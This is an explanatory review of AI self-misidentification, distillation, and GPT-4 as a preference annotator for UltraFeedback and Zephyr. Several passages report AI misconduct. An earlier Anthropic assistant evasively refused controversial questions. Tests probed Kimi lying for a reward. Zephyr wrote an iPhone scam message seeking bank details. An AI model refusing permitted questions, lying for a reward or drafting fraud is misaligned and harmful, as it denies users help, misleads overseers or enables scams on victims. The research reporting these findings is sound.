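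A few models misidentify themselves much more often. In the smaller survey, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another name in 77% of its answers, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in 39%. *CAPTA* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as "gpt-4o-mini", an OpenAI model, in all ten trials. By contrast, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and they named the wrong model family in only 4 of 320 trials.

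Indirect questions produce higher rates. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models questions such as how a museum label would finish the sentence "This creation was developed by". Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations contained a direct false claim. Questions like this encourage a model to make things up, and Krishna and Jain acknowledged that some answers might be inventions. The rates also fell quickly between versions, from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus, an Alibaba model, to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

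### What a wrong name is evidence of

A wrong name shows that a model's training included text by or about another assistant. That text may have come from the web rather than a distillation dataset, because many of ChatGPT's answers have been posted online since 2023. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used automatically generated trick questions to try to make models misidentify themselves, and compared base models with their post-trained versions. The strict score, roughly the share of attempts in which a model took another model's identity, fell from 0.211 before post-training to 0.000 after it for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 0.288 to 0.082 for Llama 3.1 70B.

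Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that base models are more heavily distilled. It seems more likely that the models picked up ChatGPT's name from web pages during pretraining and learned their own name afterwards, although developers can also deliberately add a teacher's answers to pretraining data. Models may also be guessing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models asked who wrote a text tend to name GPT and Claude, perhaps because they associate good writing with a few famous model families. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes gives its name as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. This more plausibly comes from Chinese web pages than from Anthropic secretly distilling DeepSeek.

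Distillation is a more likely explanation when a model consistently gives the same wrong name for itself. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that when Kimi K2 and K2.5 give a wrong name, it is Claude at least 95% of the time, whereas Perceptron Mk1's wrong answers are spread over more than a dozen names. Separately, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes three campaigns that used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, and accuses Kimi's developer, Moonshot, among other companies.

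Li and colleagues argued against copying because the models that misidentified themselves differed from one another in how often they used each part of speech. That is good evidence that none of them was simply ChatGPT renamed. But a model trained on some of ChatGPT's answers would still have its own habits of wording, so the comparison can't rule out distillation. A model that gives its correct name may also have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, since a developer can replace "ChatGPT" throughout a dataset in seconds without changing the opinions in it.

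*Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* tested in July 2026 whether a model that uses Claude's name also behaves like Claude. Kimi K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs when asked who it was with no other instructions. (Three days later it no longer did so, probably because Moonshot had fixed it.) But Kimi didn't write like Claude. In one set of tests, 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses used phrases like "I want to be direct with you", against 11% of Kimi's. Kimi almost never lied for a reward, but this was as true of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as of Claude. Moonshot's filter blocked 40 of 48 politically sensitive questions about China. On the other eight, all about Xinjiang, Kimi gave the Chinese government's line, while Claude answered more than 95% of such questions without censorship.

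GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, showed the reverse pattern. It gave its own name in all ten runs, but when the researchers told it that it was Claude, its share of uncensored answers about China rose from 17% to 85%, and it used more of Claude's typical phrases. Telling GLM only that a Western lab had developed it also raised the share, to between 62% and 81%, so it may have learned how Western assistants generally answer such questions rather than Claude's positions in particular.

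## GPT-4 as preference annotator

Alpaca, ShareGPT and their successors supply answers for a student model to imitate. In a preference dataset, GPT-4 can influence the student even if weaker open models wrote every answer, because its ratings determine which answers count as better.

### Constitutional AI and the first comparisons with people

The idea of AI preference labels came from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, and for each pair of answers a program picked one at random and had a language model choose between the answers in a multiple-choice question. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The model's probabilities for the two options became the label. The team produced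 182,831 comparisons this way, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on both.

Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had learned about harm from crowdworkers' labels, often refused controversial questions because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. Anthropic had asked them only to pick the less harmful answer, and few answers are less harmful than a refusal, so their choices don't show that people prefer evasion. The new assistant, which learned about harm from AI labels instead, was almost never evasive. With too much training, though, it began adding reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

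Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI preference labels with human ones in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one model on preferences from PaLM 2, Google's language model, and another on human preferences, then had people compare each with a supervised fine-tuned baseline. On summaries, the model trained on AI labels won 71% of comparisons and the one trained on human labels won 73%. In helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people rated answers for harmlessness, they judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained on AI labels and 76% from the one trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label would cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person.

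In dialogue, however, PaLM 2 disagreed with the human label on about 30% of pairs, even with the best prompts. People may therefore have liked the two finished models equally for different reasons, and an overall win rate can't show whether they would answer a question about immigration the same way. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation. They also warn that the labelling model's biases may pass into the labels, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them.

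### How UltraFeedback was built

Anthropic and Google had each used their own models as annotators. Cui and colleagues, a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing, instead used OpenAI's GPT-4 to annotate responses to all kinds of requests.

UltraFeedback draws its 63,967 requests from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, 10,000 from the WizardLM team's Evol-Instruct data and 10,000 from UltraChat. The rest came from FLAN, the collection of language tasks that Orca also used, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and FalseQA, which contains questions with false premises. The UltraFeedback team did not set out to include conversations about safety, and did not select requests for political or moral disagreement.

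For each request, a program picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to Alpaca and other small open models. The pool included several sizes of the same model so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers. Otherwise, a student model might learn that a certain style makes an answer good.

Before answering, each model also received a principle, a short instruction about how to behave. The researchers wrote one for each quality they wanted and had GPT-4 write ten more on the same pattern. Their own principle for helpfulness asks for content that is "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful". Asking for "positive" content is not neutral on every subject, since a model following that instruction might write more about the benefits of immigration than about the drawbacks.

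This produced 255,864 answers. GPT-4 then rated each one from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the ratings more consistent, the team showed GPT-4 all four answers to a request together, gave it a scoring guide for each criterion, and required a reason for every rating. In a separate pass, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score out of ten.

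### What the scoring guide leaves to GPT-4

The paper's appendix includes the guide for rating instruction-following. It begins "Evaluate alignment between output and intent" and divides a request into its goal and any restrictions, such as a required style or format. Irrelevant answers get 1, answers that meet only the goal or only the restrictions get 3 for "Partial Compliance", and answers that meet every requirement get 5.

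The guide does make one value choice, which is to have GPT-4 judge an answer by what the user wanted and not by its effect on anyone else. If a user asks for a one-sided speech against immigration, a good one should get a 5. None of the other three criteria is harmlessness, fairness or balance either, whereas harmlessness was the whole purpose of Anthropic's AI labels.

But GPT-4 has to work out what the user wanted. Someone who asks "Should immigration be reduced?" may want a verdict, in which case a survey of both sides complies only partly and deserves 3. If they want help thinking it through, the survey deserves 5 and the bare verdict 3. Both readings fit the guide, so the ranking depends on how GPT-4 tends to interpret such questions, which depends on how OpenAI trained it. Bai and colleagues argued that developers can't avoid choosing principles for an AI system, "even if they remain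 hidden or implicit". Cui and colleagues chose UltraFeedback's criteria, but many of the principles needed to apply them remained implicit in GPT-4.

In one example from the paper, GPT-4 gave higher ratings to more detailed answers. A ShareGPT user had asked for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B, an open model, recommended the morning or afternoon and suggested asking a healthcare professional about the dose. GPT-4 rated this answer 3 because it lacked detail. It rated its own answer 4, and gave 5 to two longer answers that discussed sun exposure, location and other individual factors. The user had asked only for the consensus, so the shortest answer arguably followed the instruction best.

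GPT-4's reasons for both ratings of 5 also included praise for the advice to consult a healthcare professional. The user hadn't asked for that advice, and all four answers included it. A preference for thoroughness and caution does little harm in a question about vitamins, but on immigration it would favour a long survey of views over a short verdict.

### Six ways in for OpenAI's models

GPT-4's ratings are the most obvious way OpenAI's models influenced UltraFeedback, but its models also took part at five other points.

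| Step | What OpenAI's models contributed |
|---|---|
| Requests | ChatGPT wrote or rewrote about 20,000, and people had put another 20,000 to ChatGPT |
| Answers | GPT-4 and ChatGPT were two of the 17 models in the pool |
| Answers from their students | At least seven more had trained on the output of OpenAI's models: Alpaca, Vicuna, three WizardLM models and two UltraLM models |
| Principles | GPT-4 wrote ten for every one that the researchers wrote |
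| Ratings | GPT-4 gave all of them |
| Evaluation | GPT-4 compared the finished student's answers with those of ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 |

Nine of the 17 models were OpenAI's or were trained on output from OpenAI's models. Four models were drawn at random for each request, so about 97% of requests should have at least one answer from these nine. GPT-4 also probably rated its own answer to about 15,000 requests.

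The other eight models included Bard and three Llama 2 chat models that Meta had trained with human feedback, so the pool contained answers shaped by other companies' choices. But a student could learn to prefer those answers only where GPT-4 had rated them highly.

### UltraRM

To test whether the ratings were useful, Cui and colleagues averaged each answer's four scores and trained a reward model, UltraRM, on the resulting comparisons. They started from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and tested the reward model on four datasets in which people had chosen between two answers. A version trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer people preferred 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

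Adding three human-labelled datasets to the training data raised this to 71.0%, but those datasets were also among the four tests. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, UltraRM scored 65.1% without the extra data and 65.2% with it. It seems to have learned from the extra labels what particular groups of annotators liked, but not much about human preferences in general.

The team next used UltraRM and PPO to train UltraLM, a LLaMA model already trained on ChatGPT's conversations in UltraChat. Its average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. They called the resulting model "well-aligned with human values" because it scored higher on toxicity, ethics and TruthfulQA questions. But GPT-4 was the evaluator, so the scores show that the model had learned to write answers that GPT-4 rates highly, as expected after training on GPT-4's ratings.

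The team also had people judge 266 of the comparisons. On average, the student won 64.3% of them according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. The averages are close partly because larger differences cancelled out. On UltraChat requests, the student won 46.3% according to people and 61.0% according to GPT-4. On Evol-Instruct requests, it won 68.1% according to people and 57.1% according to GPT-4.

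### Agreement with three students

Cui and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 and people agreed on individual pairs of answers. They asked three university students to mark each of 400 pairs, 100 from UltraFeedback and 100 from each of the three benchmarks, as a win, a tie or a loss. Random choices among the three options would agree 33% of the time.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
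| GPT-4 with each student | 59.1% to 60.8%, average 59.7% |
| The students with one another | 54.7% to 58.1% |
| GPT-4 with the students' majority | 68.6% |

A common way to allow for chance is to calculate how far agreement goes from the chance level towards perfect agreement. If $p$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

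This gives about 0.40 for GPT-4 with a single student, 0.34 for two students and 0.53 for GPT-4 with the majority. With only 400 pairs, each percentage could be off by about five points, so GPT-4 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. Its higher agreement with the majority is to be expected, because a majority vote removes some of each student's mistakes and quirks. Any annotator that follows the students' shared taste should therefore match the vote better than it matches one student.

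Cui and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 "better reflects the collective human preferences". The humans were three students, and the paper does not report their politics, nationality or religion. Their shared taste may be a good guide to which explanation of a Python symbol is clearer, but there is much less reason to think it represents people in general on abortion or immigration.

Nor do the 400 pairs show whether GPT-4 agreed with the students on contested subjects. Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs concerns such subjects. If agreement is $a_c$ on those pairs and $a_o$ on the ordinary ones, total agreement is

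$$A = (1-q)\,a_o + q\,a_c$$

Suppose contested subjects make up 1% of the pairs, or four out of 400, and agreement on the rest is 68.6%. Total agreement would be 67.9% if GPT-4 opposed the majority on all four, and 68.9% if it sided with them. Sampling error is several times larger than that one-point difference. GPT-4 could therefore have strong and unusual political preferences without any visible effect on its overall agreement with people.

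On a test made up entirely of contested questions, agreement with the majority of a human panel would depend more on the choice of panel than on the quality of the annotator. Where the public is evenly divided on immigration, for example, a panel of three will still produce a majority, but its view will depend on who happens to be on the panel. Comparing GPT-4 separately with people who hold different views would be more useful, but Cui and colleagues did not do this.

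### What labels cost, from people and from models

AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project from May 2023, offers a closer comparison because people and OpenAI's models labelled the same data. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. The same work cost $6 per thousand pairs from OpenAI's models, or one fiftieth as much. The models agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and another crowdworker did so 66% of the time. (This test had no ties, so chance agreement was 50%.)

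Cui and colleagues don't report what UltraFeedback cost. Its requests average 185 tokens and its answers 305. At the price Lee and colleagues used for GPT-4, $0.03 per thousand tokens read, having GPT-4 read every request and its answers once for each criterion would cost roughly $11,000. The scoring guides and GPT-4's written reasons and critiques would add to that. At AlpacaFarm's price for crowdworkers, UltraFeedback's 340,025 comparisons would cost about $102,000.

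The savings explain much of the difference in size between the datasets:

| Dataset | Annotator | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | Crowdworkers and, separately, OpenAI's models | 10,000 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 |
| Tülu 3 (for the 8-billion-parameter model) | Mostly GPT-4o | 271,409 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three to five people per pair | 7,118 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three to five people per pair | 40,476 |

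The Nectar dataset appeared in November 2023, a month after UltraFeedback. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that it also used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, and that OpenAI's terms of use can limit what companies may do with such data.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, followed UltraFeedback's method with newer models. GPT-4o rated four answers per request from 1 to 5 on the same four criteria. Some of the answers came from the model the team was training, so that it could learn from ratings of its own answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a large language model instead of human annotators, to make experiments easier to scale and repeat.

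### Which labels train better models

In AlpacaFarm, training on GPT-4's preference labels improved a model a little over half as much as training on human labels. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of the model trained on human labels to those of text-davinci-003 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the model trained on GPT-4's labels and 44% for the model before preference training. But the evaluators came from the same small pool of crowdworkers who had labelled the training data, which gave the human-labelled model an advantage. Dubois and colleagues had also kept only the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, so the human labels came from people with much the same taste as the researchers.

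GPT-4 was far more consistent than the crowdworkers. A new GPT-4 label differed from the majority of three others in about 10% of cases, compared with 35% for crowdworkers. Because GPT-4's labels contradict each other less often, a student model could more easily learn even a small political leaning from them.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, used careful human annotation to train a reward model that outscored GPT-4o on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers. The training data, from Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets, consisted of only 7,118 human-labelled pairs and earlier human ratings of the same answers. The reward model scored 94.1, while GPT-4o scored 86.7 when it picked the answers itself. The reward model led even though GPT-4 had determined some of the benchmark's correct answers, which should have favoured models that share its preferences.

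Human labels are not necessarily better than GPT-4's. On RewardBench's harder conversational questions, Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters scored above 80% after training on HelpSteer2, but no more than 60% after training on any of three older human-labelled datasets. A Llama 2 model trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, scored below 55%, barely better than guessing. That model was a tenth of the size, so it is unclear how much GPT-4's labels contributed to its low score.

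*Tulu 3*, by contrast, reports that its own mixture, labelled mostly by GPT-4o, trained a better 8-billion-parameter model than HelpSteer2 did. Results also improved when the team kept HelpSteer2's requests but used its own pipeline to replace both the answers and the human labels. The new answers came from different models, so the improvement may not be due to GPT-4o's labels.

The same team had five models label answers to the same 10,000 UltraFeedback requests. The choice of annotator hardly affected the students' average benchmark scores, which ranged from 56.6 with labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to 57.3 with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Labels from the larger Llama 3.1 405B gave 57.2. The team chose GPT-4o because it was convenient, cheap and fast. The benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, instruction-following and safety, but not the students' positions on contested questions.

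### Human labels with the disagreement removed

HelpSteer3-Preference kept OpenAI's models out of most of the process. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions labelled the answers, and Nvidia forbade them to use language models. The dataset's requests came from WildChat and ShareGPT, but Wang and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns in those conversations with text from other models. The answers came from 17 models, none of them OpenAI's. GPT-4 Turbo still judged the finished model on one of the main benchmarks, where the model's score rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10.

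Preferences varied even within this large group. One company supplied the annotators for the English and coding data, and another supplied those for the multilingual data. The first group gave strong verdicts more often than the second, which hedged more. When wrong answers were made longer, the accuracy of the reward model trained on the English set fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while that of the multilingual model fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two groups also labelled different requests, so the cause of these differences is uncertain.

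Both HelpSteer datasets also remove much of the disagreement between annotators before training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, people scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Agreement on the raw scores was moderate, at 0.489 on a version of $\kappa$ that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Wang and colleagues then kept the three closest scores for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and excluded the 22% that averaged out to no preference. Agreement rose to 0.878. HelpSteer3-Preference follows nearly the same procedure, on the grounds that a large disagreement may mean the task was "overly subjective".

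A choice between an argument for more immigration and one for less could well be subjective in this sense. Suppose three annotators prefer the first argument and score the pair −2, while two prefer the second and score it 2. The three closest scores are all −2, so the pair enters the dataset as a clear and unanimous preference for the first argument. UltraFeedback needs no such filter because GPT-4 is its only annotator.

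## From four ratings to one chosen answer

For each request in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers on four criteria and gave each answer an overall score, which makes 20 numbers. DPO can't use these numbers directly because its loss takes one chosen answer and one rejected answer. The developer who trains the student decides how to reduce the numbers to such a pair, a step called binarization.

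### A choice of weights

Suppose a user asks "Should immigration be reduced?" Answer A says yes and argues the case well, but it exaggerates the evidence and admits no doubt. Answer B is a competent survey of both sides. GPT-4 might rate them like this:

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean with equal weights | Mean with half the weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
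| Answer A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 4.17 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, B wins. If helpfulness counts for half and the other three criteria for a sixth each, A wins. More generally, let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and let the other criteria share the rest equally. A's score is then

$$5w + \tfrac{10}{3}(1-w)$$

which is above 4 whenever $w$ is above 0.4. The answers and GPT-4's ratings are the same throughout, and only the developer's view of how much helpfulness matters has changed. Equal weights may look neutral, but they are a choice too, since they let one extra point for helpfulness make up for one lost point for honesty.

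GPT-4's four ratings conflict often enough that researchers have built a benchmark from the conflicts. *CoPL* (2025) describes a version of UltraFeedback with imaginary users, grouped by the one criterion they care about. A user in the helpfulness group would choose A, and one in the honesty group would choose B. The smallest version has two groups and keeps only the pairs on which they disagree.

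Binarization also discards the margin. With equal weights, B beats A by a quarter of a point, but DPO treats the pair the same as one in which an excellent answer beat nonsense. A slight bias in the annotator is most likely to decide the result when the scores are this close. Some later methods keep the margin. *iREPO* (2024), for example, uses the two scores in its loss function instead of a binary label.

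### Zephyr

The best-known model trained on binarized UltraFeedback came from Hugging Face in October 2023, the same month as the dataset. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) set out to train a small chat model without human annotation. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open base model with 7 billion parameters, on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote both sides. Their first attempt often opened its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalization in UltraChat and filtered out such answers, leaving about 200,000 of its 1.47 million conversations.

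They then binarized UltraFeedback. For each request, they took the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. Their paper describes the highest score as the highest mean, but *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the binarized dataset uses GPT-4's overall score. The dataset contains 61,100 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Four answers can be paired in six ways, so five of every six possible pairs went unused.

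Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random, rather than always using the worst, to add variety and make the task harder. This may have reduced performance somewhat. *ActiveUltraFeedback* generated new answers to UltraFeedback's requests and compared several rules for pairing them. Pairing the best answer with the worst raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.111 from 0.506, while UltraFeedback's usual rule raised it by only 0.036.

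DPO took a few hours on 16 processors. GPT-4 then judged the resulting model's answers on two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, and AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answer beats one from text-davinci-003.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-ranked answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
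| The same first step, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Zephyr (three passes of DPO) | 7.34 | 90.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, trained with human feedback | 6.86 | 92.7% |

On MT-Bench, Zephyr beat a model ten times its size that Meta had trained with expensive human feedback. In the middle rows, imitating the top-ranked answers made the model worse, while learning to prefer them to other answers made it better, at least on MT-Bench. (The AlpacaEval gain from one pass of DPO is too small to distinguish from chance.) The model therefore seems to have learned more from GPT-4's ranking than from the text of the winning answers. Tunstall and colleagues caution that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it, so part of the improvement may reflect preferences Zephyr shares with GPT-4.

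*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) similarly concluded that GPT-4's choices between answers matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them. It compared students trained on answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in UltraFeedback's pool and found little difference in overall performance. But GPT-4 ordered the pairs in all three subsets, so the experiment didn't test what a different annotator would have changed.

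A sample conversation in *Zephyr* shows the kind of behaviour the ranking can encourage. A user wrote "I want you to roast me." Before DPO, the model insulted the user's cooking and taste in music. After DPO, it offered "constructive criticism" and recommended active listening and better time management. The second reply is kinder, but it isn't what the user asked for. A single sample proves little, but this one is consistent with the student having learned to prefer a polite, instructive tone.

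After one pass through the data, the model ranked the two answers in every training pair in the same order as the labels. Tunstall and colleagues saw this as severe overfitting and were surprised that further passes still raised the benchmark scores. UltraFeedback turned out to contain many mislabelled pairs, and a model that fits every pair fits those too.

### Bad answers with top scores

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found the problem when its staff loaded UltraFeedback into their own tool, sorted it by score and read the top answers. Some were poor, and GPT-4's written critiques of them were highly negative, yet their overall score in the dataset was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Zephyr team. It later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

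The 2,000 errors affect less than 1% of UltraFeedback's 255,864 answers, but binarization magnifies their effect. An answer with a false 10 will nearly always have the highest score for its request, so it becomes the chosen one. The errors could therefore have affected about 3% of the pairs. In those pairs, DPO would train the student to prefer an answer that GPT-4 had judged to be bad.

While working on a fix for the original dataset, Argilla made a new binarized dataset from the mean of the four ratings, which the error hadn't affected. The chosen answer changed in about half of the cases. Argilla used the new dataset and Zephyr's recipe to train Notus, also a 7-billion-parameter model. Argilla reported that Notus scored higher than both Zephyr and Anthropic's Claude 2 on AlpacaEval.

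The scoring error can explain only a small part of that half. In most of the other cases, GPT-4 had judged the same four answers twice, and a different one came out on top depending on whether it gave an overall score or four separate ratings. Two random picks from four answers would match 25% of the time. Using the earlier formula for agreement beyond chance, a 50% match gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.50 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.33$$

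which is about as low as the agreement between two of the university students who checked UltraFeedback's labels, although their task was different. Ties explain some of it, because several answers can share the highest mean, and the choice among them is then arbitrary.

Cui and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of score by training a reward model on each, adding the same human-labelled datasets to both. On three of their four tests of human preference, the two models scored within a point of each other. On the fourth, OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, the model trained on the four ratings was right 65.2% of the time and the one trained on overall scores 62.0%. They suggested that this was because separate criteria may be more precise than one overall number, and because GPT-4 saw all four answers together when it gave the ratings but only one at a time when it gave the overall scores.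 The scoring error may also have contributed. Argilla left open which kind of score would train the better model once the data were correct.

If half the chosen answers can change while the model still does well on AlpacaEval, that benchmark is a poor measure of what those answers contain. Zephyr and Notus might give quite different answers about immigration without any visible effect on their win rates.

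### Benchmark questions in the training data

UltraFeedback's second fault was that it included every question from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Tunstall and colleagues used to evaluate Zephyr. Cui and colleagues had included the questions to help models learn to be truthful. Zephyr scored 57.4 on TruthfulQA, the best result among the models of its size and well above the 44.9 of Llama 2 Chat 70B. If its training pairs included those questions, each with an answer that GPT-4 had scored highly, the result is weak evidence of how truthful Zephyr would be on new ones.

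The overlap also weakens Cui and colleagues' claim that their own student model was aligned with human values. They based that claim partly on the student's TruthfulQA score, but the reward model that guided its training had learned from TruthfulQA's questions.

In the Hugging Face discussion *TruthfulQA contamination*, a user called YodelJudo credits the Allen Institute for AI with finding the overlap and lists cleaned datasets from the institute and Argilla. According to Argilla's *preference datasets for dpo*, Argilla first removed the TruthfulQA questions, then made another dataset that pairs the chosen answer with every rejected answer instead of one at random. Some overlap remained in later collections. *SmolTulu* (2024) measured TruthfulQA contamination of 0.61% in Tülu 3's preference data.

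### Checking the order with another model

Argilla found the errors by reading, while Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open preference datasets automatically in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They had a reward model, FsfairX, score both answers in every pair. If the recorded order is sound, the chosen answer should usually score higher.

It did so in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the datasets: UltraFeedback, Tülu 3's preference data, HelpSteer2 (which has human labels), and ORPO, a mixture of existing datasets. Random labels would give 50%. Agreement was higher on the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, in which the rejected answer is a program with a deliberately inserted bug.

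Djuhera and colleagues describe FsfairX as independent, but its training data included UltraFeedback. This overlap should have raised its agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, which makes the disagreement rate of about a quarter more surprising.

The disagreement could come from mistakes or from different standards, and the rate alone can't show which. Suppose GPT-4 and FsfairX have exactly the same standard, but each makes independent mistakes on a share $e$ of the pairs. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

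$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

When $e$ is 15%, this comes to about 75%. But two judges who never make mistakes would also agree 75% of the time if they valued different things and therefore chose different answers in a quarter of the pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues treat most of the disagreement as noise. They point out that GPT-4 often gave two answers the same score, and that people often disagreed with GPT-4 in Cui and colleagues' test. They removed every pair that FsfairX ranked differently and trained student models on the rest. The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks.

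| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

Every average rose, even though the students had less data. This is good evidence that many of the disputed labels were wrong or useless for the skills the benchmarks measure. Those skills are mainly mathematics, programming, knowledge and reasoning, where an answer is usually right or wrong. A pair about a contested moral question could be removed because its label conflicted with FsfairX's scores, and these benchmarks would not show the effect.

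Two other results suggest that standards matter too. HelpSteer2's human labels conflicted with FsfairX about as often as GPT-4's did, so the problem isn't limited to GPT-4. Agreement was highest on code with planted bugs, which leaves the least room for differences of opinion, although such bugs may also be easier to spot.

When a developer removes the disputed pairs from HelpSteer2, the remaining human choices are the ones that agree with a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's ratings. Filtering can therefore move a dataset towards GPT-4's preferences even if people wrote every label in it.

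### Helpful or safe

A better way to tell mistakes from different standards is to score the same pairs with models that are known to have different standards. *Helpful or Safe*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, did this with 500 random pairs from binarized UltraFeedback. It used three scorers:

| Scorer | What it rewards | Agreement with UltraFeedback's order |
|---|---|---|
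| Skywork-Reward-V2 | General quality | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, default score | General quality | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM, safety score | Safe answers | 45.2% |

Skywork's developers did not train it on UltraFeedback, so its 73% supports Djuhera and colleagues' estimate without the overlap that affected FsfairX. ArmoRM's safety score comes from a part of the model trained on a separate collection of safety labels. It agreed with UltraFeedback's labels slightly less often than chance, though a safety scorer should agree at least somewhat more often than chance if those labels measured some universal quality. The paper concludes that the labels are consistent with one particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, and that other tradeoffs would have been reasonable.

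The gap between roughly 74% and 45% is large and hard to explain by chance. The evidence that the safety scorer does worse than chance is much weaker. It agreed with UltraFeedback's order on 226 of the 500 pairs, only 24 short of half, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to just under 50%. On this evidence, UltraFeedback's order is close to unrelated to safety. If helpful but less safe responses were regularly ranked higher, the figure should have been far lower.

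The sample probably contained few pairs that involved safety. Djuhera and colleagues found that an automatic classifier rated 95% to 98% of the examples in each of their datasets as safe. At that rate, 500 random pairs would include 10 to 25 unsafe ones. If the safety scorer rejected UltraFeedback's choice in all 25 and split evenly on the other 475, agreement would still be 47.5%. Anything lower must come from chance or from ordinary requests, where the scorer may be responding to something like length or caution. A sample of only risky requests would be a much better test.

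The paper attributes the tradeoff to binarization, which forces a choice whenever helpfulness and safety conflict. But UltraFeedback left out safety before binarization, because GPT-4 never rated it. A developer who kept all four ratings, or weighted them differently, still couldn't recover a safety judgment. Binarization can settle a conflict between honesty and helpfulness, as in the immigration example, only because GPT-4 rated both. Researchers could also use the same method to look for political leanings, with scorers trained on the choices of people who disagree about immigration.

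Labels that favour helpfulness don't necessarily make a model unsafe. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) first trained three models to act safely and then used DPO to make them more helpful. At the default strength, 94% of the safety gains survived, and at a higher strength, 90%. Zephyr, however, had no earlier safety training, and Tunstall and colleagues had left safety out of their aims. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details, and added a disclaimer saying the message was for educational purposes.

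## Biases of AI judges, and their use in ranking models

GPT-4 rated the answers in Zephyr's training data and also gave the benchmark scores that made Zephyr famous. Developers use such scores to help decide which version of a model to release, so both the annotator's and the evaluator's preferences affect the released model.
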